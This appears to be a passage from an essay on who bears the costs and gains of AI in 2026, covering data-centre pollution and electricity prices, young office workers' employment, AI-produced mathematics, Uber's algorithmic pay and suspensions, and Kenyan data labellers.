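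Nobody has established how much the turbines worsened the air. A firm hired by the city took samples at three places on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Time magazine reported that August that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found peak nitrogen dioxide levels right around the site to be 79% higher than before xAI arrived. Two days are too few to represent a year, and a rise in peaks is weak evidence about average exposure. Months of ground-level readings from before and after the turbines started would be much better evidence than either.

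Residents' main legal recourse was the federal Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice. The law centre gave notice in June 2025 on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the county issued its permit about two weeks later. For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also treated them as temporary. The US Environmental Protection Agency rejected that interpretation in January 2026. In March Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines, and in April the NAACP sued over 27 that were already there. Epoch AI estimates that by September Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in the world, with 946 MW for its computers.

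The law eventually constrained xAI in Memphis, but only after the turbines had run for about a year. A company that can build a data centre in four months can finish before regulators decide which rules apply.

Memphis also gained from Colossus. The city projected roughly $12 million in property tax from xAI in the first year, and the council reserved a quarter of the company's city property tax for neighbourhoods within five miles of the site. The people nearest the turbines would therefore benefit from about $3 million a year. Local business leaders expected a few hundred permanent jobs, far fewer than construction provided. This is typical of data centres, which cost billions of dollars but need few staff once running.

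Colossus also draws its cooling water from the aquifer that supplies the city's taps. xAI promised an $80 million plant that would let it use treated wastewater instead. Nationally, data centres' direct water use is modest. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. Water is a serious problem mainly in dry places. Marciniak describes a case in Chile, where in 2024 a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because the assessment had ignored the effects of climate change on the local aquifer. Google then switched to an air-cooled design, which saves water but usually uses more electricity.

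### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mentioned electricity bills, water and air pollution.

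These results probably overstate national opposition, since measures get on the ballot where people are already angry. But they show that a town can stop a data centre before anyone builds it, which is far easier than correcting the harm afterwards.

A local vote protects residents better from noise and exhaust than from higher electricity bills. If a town in Pennsylvania turns down a data centre and the developer builds it in Ohio, the town avoids the noise and exhaust but gives up the tax revenue. Both states are in PJM, so the data centre still adds to the demand that sets the capacity price for the town's residents. Ohio residents may welcome it for the tax revenue while customers in 12 other states help pay for the power stations. Only Congress, the federal regulator or PJM could make a rule that covers all these customers.

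### Dearer phones and a larger economy

Some of the costs fall on people who live nowhere near a data centre. AI chips need a lot of memory, and the companies that make memory chips also supply phone and computer makers. Long-term supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market research firm IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to each fall by about 14%.

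Part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap phones disappearing, so it doesn't mean that every phone costs 29% more. But losing those phones hurts the people who buy them. IDC expects the industry to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Many of the people who would have bought the missing phones live in poor countries, where a phone is often a household's only computer. As with capacity prices, much of what buyers lose goes to someone else, here the makers of memory chips. By contrast, nobody gains when people in Memphis breathe the exhaust.

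Building data centres has also enlarged the US economy, which must be weighed against these costs. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that it has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money is spent on imports such as chips, which add to other countries' GDP. He puts the gain at about 0.6% when he includes the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

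In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, 0.3% is almost $100 billion a year, about 15 times the $6.3 billion that Bowring attributes to data centres in PJM's latest auction. The comparison leaves out other grids, pollution and the cost of phones, but the total could well be positive even with them.

The people who gain are mostly not the ones who pay. The first 0.3% goes to construction workers and electricians, landowners, and companies that make equipment in the United States. The rest depends on rising share prices, which make shareholders richer and more willing to spend. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Shops and restaurants gain when those households spend more, but a tenant in Chicago who owns no shares and whose job is unrelated to the boom may notice only the extra $9.40 a month on the electricity bill.

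Higher productivity could spread the benefits further through lower prices or better wages, but Furman calls the signs of it so far "debatable and not large". Until those gains arrive, the most direct way to compensate that tenant is to charge data centres for the extra capacity they require. Going by Furman's figures, the money going into the boom could easily cover the charge.

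## Entry-level office work: who loses and who gains from automation

Companies pay for this computing power partly because they expect it to do work they now pay people for. Whether workers end up richer or poorer depends on how much of their work it takes over and who keeps the savings. People in their early twenties looking for office jobs appear to be the first to lose out, though economists disagree about how much of their difficulty finding work is due to AI.

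### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's anonymised records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The three Stanford economists published the first version in August 2025, and the latest version follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

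They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divide them into five groups. Bookkeepers, receptionists and software developers rank high, while cleaners and labourers rank low. They then track how many people aged 22 to 25 work in each group, starting in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By June 2026, employment at that age had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. If each kind of job had employed 100 young people at the start, the exposed jobs would now employ 89 and the rest 110. The study's headline figure, 19%, is how far 89 falls below 110. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so 19% is not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared.

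The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show nothing similar, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so these firms have not seen mass job losses.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, employers have taken on fewer young workers in exposed jobs, while those already in such jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. This makes the harm hard to contest, because a graduate whom nobody hired has no employer to complain about and cannot tell whether AI was a factor. A dismissed worker, by contrast, may have a right to notice or severance pay, and a union may take up her case.

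The effect of AI on jobs also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands a task over or works on it together with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over is common, but found no such pattern in occupations where working together is common. Workers in their forties did slightly better in the second kind of occupation. One possible explanation is that language models are best at knowledge that people write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while older workers also know things they learned on the job, such as which clients pay late.

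### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, compares white-collar employment in the United States with its trend from 2005 to 2019. The Burning Glass Institute wrote the report, which Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*, together with RAISE US, an organisation that Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. If the earlier trend had continued, the country would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, about 1.5 million fewer.

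White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers also never created another 800,000 white-collar jobs that the trend predicted. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which fits the payroll data.

The report's figure of 1.5 million comes from comparing the real economy with a hypothetical one in which office work kept growing as if there had been no pandemic and no steep rise in interest rates. The figure is therefore only as reliable as that assumed trend, and the report acknowledges that the pandemic and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compare young workers with other young workers in the same economy.

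They also found that, in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is modest, and advertisements don't measure hiring directly, but it occurred in the industries where one would expect AI to have an effect.

If the drop lasts, it will also affect employers. A firm that takes on fewer trainees saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced people from its competitors later. If most firms do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit. Each firm's saving therefore harms the others, as well as the young people who never get the experience they need to advance.

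### What the Danish records show

Unlike the American studies, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has data on which employers had adopted AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, from accountants to teachers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

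Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. A simple comparison of earnings would have been misleading, because people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than people who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but they already earned about that much more before ChatGPT existed. After its release, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from other people's. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

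Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, much as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard also calculated the largest effect consistent with their data. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and encouragement could have lowered the share of early-career workers there by at most 0.33 percentage points, or 0.14 points across all workplaces. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8%, so adoption could explain at most a quarter of the decline.

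### Why the studies disagree

Timing is part of the answer. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot rather than an agent, and the gap in the American payroll data has widened since then.

The studies also make different comparisons. Suppose a manager stops hiring junior accountants because she expects AI to do their work next year. Her firm has not adopted AI, so it belongs to the comparison group in the Danish study, and her decision makes the effect of AI look smaller. A comparison between occupations would capture her decision, but it would also capture anything else that has hurt accountants but not cleaners since 2022.

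Rising interest rates are one of several possible explanations. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to interest rates in the past, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only narrowed from 17.9% to 17.8%. This suggests that interest rates do not explain the gap, but it is not decisive, because their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that make goods, and the disputed jobs are in offices.

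Pandemic over-hiring doesn't easily explain the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. Their employment in these jobs did boom relative to other jobs during the pandemic, but that gain had disappeared by November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, yet employment in exposed jobs fell by about another 18% relative to the rest.

Adjusting for education makes the most difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to 9%. In a second sample of firms, it shrank from 19% to 6%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It is unclear how to interpret this. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes much of the effect the economists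 are trying to measure.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13% in that sample and 2% in a large government household survey. The results are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is above 20% in both sources, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. So the 19% figure probably describes large private employers of office workers fairly well, but it doesn't apply to the whole country.

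AI has probably reduced the hiring of young office workers in large American firms. The gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked, and it is widest where people use AI to replace work, which neither interest rates nor over-hiring would explain. But nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

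### Tasks, output and wages

Young people could lose out while workers as a whole gain, or everyone who works for a living could lose. A simple model based on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo helps distinguish these possibilities.

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks. Either people or machines do each task, and every task earns the same share of total income. The labour share, which is the part of total income paid for work, then equals the share of tasks that people do:

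total wages = output × share of tasks done by people.

If output is 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, total wages are 60 and the owners of machines get 40. Now suppose machines take over some of those tasks, so that people do 50%.

| Output | Share of tasks done by people | Total wages | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
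| 140 | 50% | 70 | 70 |

If output stays at 100, wages fall from 60 to 50. Output has to rise to 120 for wages to return to 60, and the owners of the machines then receive the whole increase of 20. Workers gain only if output grows beyond 120.

At 2% a year, output takes about nine years to grow by 20%. If firms hand over a tenth of all tasks in three years and growth stays at 2%, total wages will fall before they recover. To keep total wages from falling, output must be multiplied by the ratio of the old human share to the new one, so a fall from 60% to 30% would require output to double. If the human share approached zero, no plausible growth would keep wages up, and people would also lose the political influence that comes from being needed at work.

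These results depend on strong assumptions, including that a task keeps its share of income however cheap it becomes. Computers made arithmetic almost free, and firms now spend very little on it. If AI makes bookkeeping almost free too, spending may shift to tasks that still need people, and the labour share could fall by less than the model predicts or even rise.

The list of tasks is also fixed, although new technology creates new tasks for people, which raise the human share again. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with 8% elsewhere. These included checking chatbot output and writing rules for chatbot use.

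The model also assumes that competition leaves no extra profit. If one dominant company could keep 10 of the 120 as monopoly profit, only 110 would be left to divide, and wages would be 55.

Finally, the model treats workers as a single group. Total wages could stay at 60 while money moves from 23-year-olds to 45-year-olds, and the American payroll data suggest something like this may be happening.

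### Who has received the gains so far

AI makes some workers faster. Marciniak cites an experiment with 453 professionals in which writing tasks took 40% less time with ChatGPT, and a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI. In both cases, the weaker or less experienced workers improved most.

The technology helps beginners most, yet employers then hire fewer of them, possibly because the same work now takes fewer people. If 100 agents each become 15% more productive, 87 can handle the same number of calls. The firm will keep all 100 only if it has useful work for the other 13, for example because cheaper or better support attracts more customers.

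Workers do not seem to have received much of the gain as pay. Nearly 98% of the Danish chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings, and official records match their answers. Most of them spend the time they save on other tasks, so their employers presumably get more work for the same money. Some workers may also have an easier or more interesting day, which earnings records do not show.

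Earnings grew by 12 percentage points more for users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes. However, people often switch occupations for higher pay, so comparing these users with other switchers would better show AI's effect.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 American occupations and finds that real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in those where people used AI heavily, while employment did not change. It estimates that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, with the largest effects on the lowest paid. Edlich and Slok think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

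Edlich and Slok's result is almost the reverse of that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found fewer young workers and little difference in pay. Their payroll study is more convincing on this point because it follows individual workers. But it gives Edlich and Slok some support, since real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same firm. Edlich and Slok both work for Apollo, an investment company, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much workers are losing to shareholders.

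Customers have gained in some markets at the direct expense of the people they used to hire. Marciniak cites evidence that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators, including those with strong records, lost work and income after those tools came out. Their former clients can get a passable illustration or translation for almost nothing.

Large firms appear to have gained too. In another study that Marciniak describes, American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, but the gains went mainly to firms that were already large. Successful firms may have more money to invest in AI, so the investment may not have caused all of the growth.

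Finance, information and business services have continued to expand since late 2022 while shedding jobs, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). Output per worker in these industries has therefore risen. The savings may have gone to higher profits, lower prices or both, but none of these studies traces them far enough to tell. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use some of the revenue to create jobs in fields such as caregiving and education. Others propose taxes or funds that would share it out.

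### Mathematics in 2026

AI has gone further in mathematics than in most offices, and the gains are easier to see because mathematicians publish their results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven.

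In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

These are large gains, and anyone can use a published theorem for free. Individual mathematicians have also benefited. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his stage of career. He has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic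 about their own work, and a fair number had already had some limited help from AI.

A proof that nobody understands is worth less than one that people can learn from. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer has confirmed that the proof is correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand why it works.

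Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had warned about this on 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. OpenAI released its manuscripts less than four weeks later.

Even if the medallists are right, the proofs still have some value, because people can study a correct proof and explain it later, but someone has to do that work. tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, complains that users post important counterexamples on social media with no intention of writing them up, and leave other mathematicians "to pick up the pieces". A company that publishes hundreds of results at once does something similar on a larger scale, since it gets the publicity while universities pay the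 people who read, check and explain them.

Mathematicians also disagree with the companies about credit, which universities use to decide whom to hire. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

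Neither practice gives much information about the people whose work the model built on. A group of mostly early-career mathematicians spent almost two years preparing a computer-checked proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. An AI company then finished the proof with its own system, Gauss, which relied on the group's planning. Hiring committees mainly notice finished proofs, so the group had reason to worry about how the company would announce this one.

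Early-career mathematicians are pessimistic about their prospects. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT, reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they may well be more pessimistic now.

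The survey is too weak to show "what a dying field looks like", which is how Romero (2026) describes it in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. It began as a questionnaire for the researchers' own department and spread from one university to the next, and worried people were probably more likely to fill it in and pass it on. A lower chance of staying could also mean only a drop from 90% to 85%. Records of how many people leave over the next few years would be much better evidence.

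More than half of the young mathematicians in the survey who use AI in their research said they do not like using it, but over 60% pay for a subscription themselves, according to DeepTech. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top version of ChatGPT, often out of a modest stipend, mainly because they fear falling behind in publishing. But academic jobs are limited, so if every applicant buys the same subscription, none of them gains an advantage and OpenAI collects $2,400 a year from each.

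## Uber drivers and Kenyan data labellers: workers directed by software

Instead of replacing workers with software, some companies use it to assign, price, monitor or discipline their work. This is called algorithmic management. About 100,000 people in the UK drive for Uber, which uses software for nearly everything a taxi firm's dispatcher used to do. In Kenya, people who label data for AI companies work under both software and human supervisors, often through a contractor.

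### How Uber offers and prices a trip

When a passenger requests a ride, Uber's software picks a driver and shows them the pay and destination. According to Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2023), drivers can accept, reject or ignore any offer. The pay may be higher if the passenger is far away, and lower for a short trip in an area with many drivers.

Uber drivers used to be able to check how Uber calculated their pay. Fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the whole UK. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, so Uber's share changes from trip to trip, and a higher fare no longer automatically raises the driver's pay. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids them to ask. Since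 about the end of 2024, Uber has shown them a weekly average of its share.

### The Oxford study of drivers' pay

European and British law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, made such requests for Uber drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 volunteers, who made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

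Uber pays drivers only from when they accept a trip until they drop the passenger off. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court agreed with a tribunal that drivers are also working while they are logged in and available. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay using both definitions of working time, adjusting for inflation but not deducting fuel, insurance or other costs.

| Average hourly pay | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
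|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Hourly earnings fell mostly because drivers spent more of their logged-in time waiting. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time drivers spent on paid work, about 60% before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, they would have earned about £21.50 an hour, about 65p less than before.

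Waiting drivers cost Uber almost nothing and help it send passengers a car quickly, so it has little reason to limit their number. Each new driver gains some work but makes the others wait longer. However, some drivers may be earning money through a rival's app while Uber's records show them as available.

Uber says it still keeps about the same share of fares, and the mean is still 25%, but the median has risen to 29%. On some trips Uber keeps more than half the fare, while on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. It tends to take a larger share of expensive trips, which an average of percentages doesn't show. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £13 of the £40 total, compared with £10 if it took a fixed 25%.

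Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount Uber keeps per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. They do not say these figures are adjusted for inflation, and British prices rose by at least a fifth between the two periods, so the real increase is probably less than half that.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. This comparison is stronger evidence than the overall average because it follows the same people. Drivers who joined after the change did better than these 114.

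The least convincing result is about predictability. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, which they take as a sign that drivers' experience had lost its value. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. Since these older trips predicted recent pay well, the −54 may have more to do with a change in how Uber recorded fares in 2022, which the paper describes elsewhere.

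The sample is also a problem because the volunteers had signed up with a campaign group and may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. They make up about 0.25% of UK drivers. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and Binns and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. The finding that Uber's share now varies is much safer, because a fixed commission would give Uber the same share of every fare. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) put Uber's overall share at 30%, using 76,625 rides by 45 drivers.

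Uber replied that it did "not recognise the figures", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It pointed out that its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or drivers work longer hours. Uber has every driver's records and could settle the question by publishing average pay per logged-in hour.

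### Losing an account

Drivers can turn down a badly paid trip and wait for another, but they cannot earn anything from Uber while their account is suspended. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended some European drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare, and others for low customer ratings. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that Uber had made these decisions without any human involvement. European law forbids this when a decision seriously affects someone, and the authority fined Uber €824,990,000.

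The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed the fine. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's reply that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber says these were usually brief, but a driver with weekly car payments may not be able to afford even a brief suspension.

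In *Understanding why drivers lose account access*, Uber now promises "meaningful human review at all stages of our investigation process". Drivers it deactivates over safety, risk or fraud have four months to request a review. Uber can still remove access without warning in some cases, and it runs the reviews itself.

Drivers have had some success in court, but it has come slowly. More than 170 of them complained to the French regulator in 2020, six years before the fine, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who lost income would have to sue for compensation. In a different case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision. Uber did not comply, and six months later the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to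 Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The newest case, a claim over pay that Worker Info Exchange is leading in Amsterdam, covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The organisation alleges that Uber uses data about each driver to set a personalised rate. Drivers fear this rate is the least they will accept. Uber denies adjusting the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour.

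In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company's focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He may have meant tailoring pay to each driver, or only matching drivers with trips whose price Uber had already set. Drivers cannot tell which, because they see only their own offers.

### Labelling data in Kenya

AI companies need labelled data because models cannot learn some distinctions without examples marked by people. To build a hate speech filter, a company needs labellers to sort thousands of passages into hateful and harmless. Developers then train the filter to reproduce those choices. Labellers also outline pedestrians in photographs for self-driving cars, and choose the better of two chatbot answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give more answers like it.

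Content moderators do closely related work. They decide whether a post may stay on a social network, and companies reuse their decisions as training data. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, so at least 53 did both.

AI companies rarely employ data labellers themselves. In the best-known case, OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, whose staff in Nairobi labelled descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse. OpenAI used the labels to help build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said its rate also had to cover supervisors, benefits and other costs.

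The most detailed account since then is *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 81 data workers, nearly all of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered about pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less. Of the 62 who reported their hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. Of the 63 who described the problems they had faced, 54 mentioned high emotional stress and 47 mentioned a lack of psychological support.

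The survey mostly covers former moderators who were in touch with a union, so these figures describe them much better than they describe other workers. Five of the paper's eight authors are officers of the African Content Moderators Union, which distributed the questionnaire through its own network. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work and only 21 had ever labelled data.

Software directs some workers more than others, depending on who hires them. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish outsourcing companies like Sama, which have human managers, from online platforms, which rely on algorithmic management. One manager at an outsourcing company said he enforced a quota of 50 tasks a day by directly pressuring his team. A labeller on a platform may have nobody to argue with. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya, many of whom learned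 by email that they had lost their accounts.

Labelling pays poorly by American standards, but many Kenyans earn less. Pidoux and colleagues compare their respondents' pay with a national average of $590 a month, which is a poor guide to the earnings of the street traders and casual labourers who make up much of the workforce. Most of the respondents who gave their pay earned between $251 and $500 a month, while Kenya's economic output is less than $200 a month per person.

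There is also experimental evidence from before the current AI boom. Economists at MIT ran a trial in Nairobi that randomly offered some applicants training and a referral for a job at Sama. Those who received both later had higher average earnings than a control group. This suggests labelling can be a good job by local standards, at least for people who would otherwise struggle to find office work, though the trial did not test how reading about child abuse all day affects workers.

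More than 180 moderators sued Meta, Sama and another contractor, Majorel, in Kenya in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the case to go ahead. The ruling matters for labellers too, because companies that hire through contractors could otherwise avoid the courts of the country where people do the work. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed reports in which a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 moderators. All 144 were claimants who had volunteered for assessment, so the reports are evidence of serious harm but not of how common it is.

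Workers have also organised. Moderators formed their union in 2023, and Kenyan labellers founded a Data Labelers Association around the start of 2025. Speaking up is risky for workers on short contracts. Two of the union's officers lost their jobs when Facebook's moderation work moved from Sama to Majorel, and they regard the loss of their jobs as retaliation. Whatever the motive, a client can end hundreds of jobs by changing contractors, without singling out any worker for dismissal.

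### Does the idea of domination fit?

Some philosophers would see a wrong here even if the pay were good and the work pleasant. They call it domination, which means being subject to another's unaccountable power, even when the other uses it kindly. Philip Pettit, who did much to revive the idea in the 1990s, gives the example of a slave whose good-natured master never beats him and lets him do as he pleases. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than an absence of interference. In his view the slave is not free at all, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to live knowing that.

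Critics reply that ordinary ideas of freedom can already explain this case. If the slave must flatter his master to avoid a beating, he has lost the option of being rude to him. If there is truly no chance of a beating, it is less clear what he lacks. Critics also object that the concept covers too much, since a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on anyone. The second objection is a good reason to require more than the mere possibility of interference.

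In Marciniak's view, private power most threatens people's rights when they need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to get a decision reviewed. These conditions can serve as a stricter test.

A student who drives on Saturday evenings does not meet the first condition, because she can stop driving. A full-time driver with a car loan needs the work. He can switch to another app, but it may use similar software. The concept fits him well if Uber suspended him between 2018 and 2022 without a human reviewing his case, and he had to wait years for a regulator to object.

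It applies less clearly to pay, because a driver sees each offer before accepting it. Uber relies heavily on this point, which has some force, but drivers still have no say in the rules that produce the offers. In 2023 Uber replaced those rules, and one driver told Binns and colleagues that he and others had agreed "because we do not have any other option". On some trips, Uber pays the driver more than the passenger paid. This is a mild version of the master's kindness, since a driver cannot see which trips these are or count on them to continue, though unlike a slave he can quit.

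Kenyan labellers are in a weaker position. Of the 63 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts lasted, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract at all. An employer can get rid of workers on such short contracts by letting the contracts expire. About four-fifths of those who described their problems feared reprisals for speaking up, and two-thirds mentioned strict confidentiality agreements, which make it harder to complain to anyone outside.

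Good pay can increase workers' dependence. The more a job pays above a worker's next best option, the more she loses by annoying whoever renews her contract. So the evidence that labelling is better than the local alternatives suggests that Kenyans wouldn't be better off without it, but the people who provide the work may still dominate them.

It is harder to say who dominates the labellers. A manager at Sama may decide whether to renew a labeller's contract, but Sama depends on clients that can take their business elsewhere. The client has more power than the manager and may not know any worker's name. Pettit's master and slave know each other, whereas labellers work under a chain of contractors in which each company can blame the next.

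Uber's software has no power of its own, because people at the company choose what it should maximise and can change it whenever they like. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is direct alignment working as intended, which is a different problem from software that acts against its owner's wishes.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

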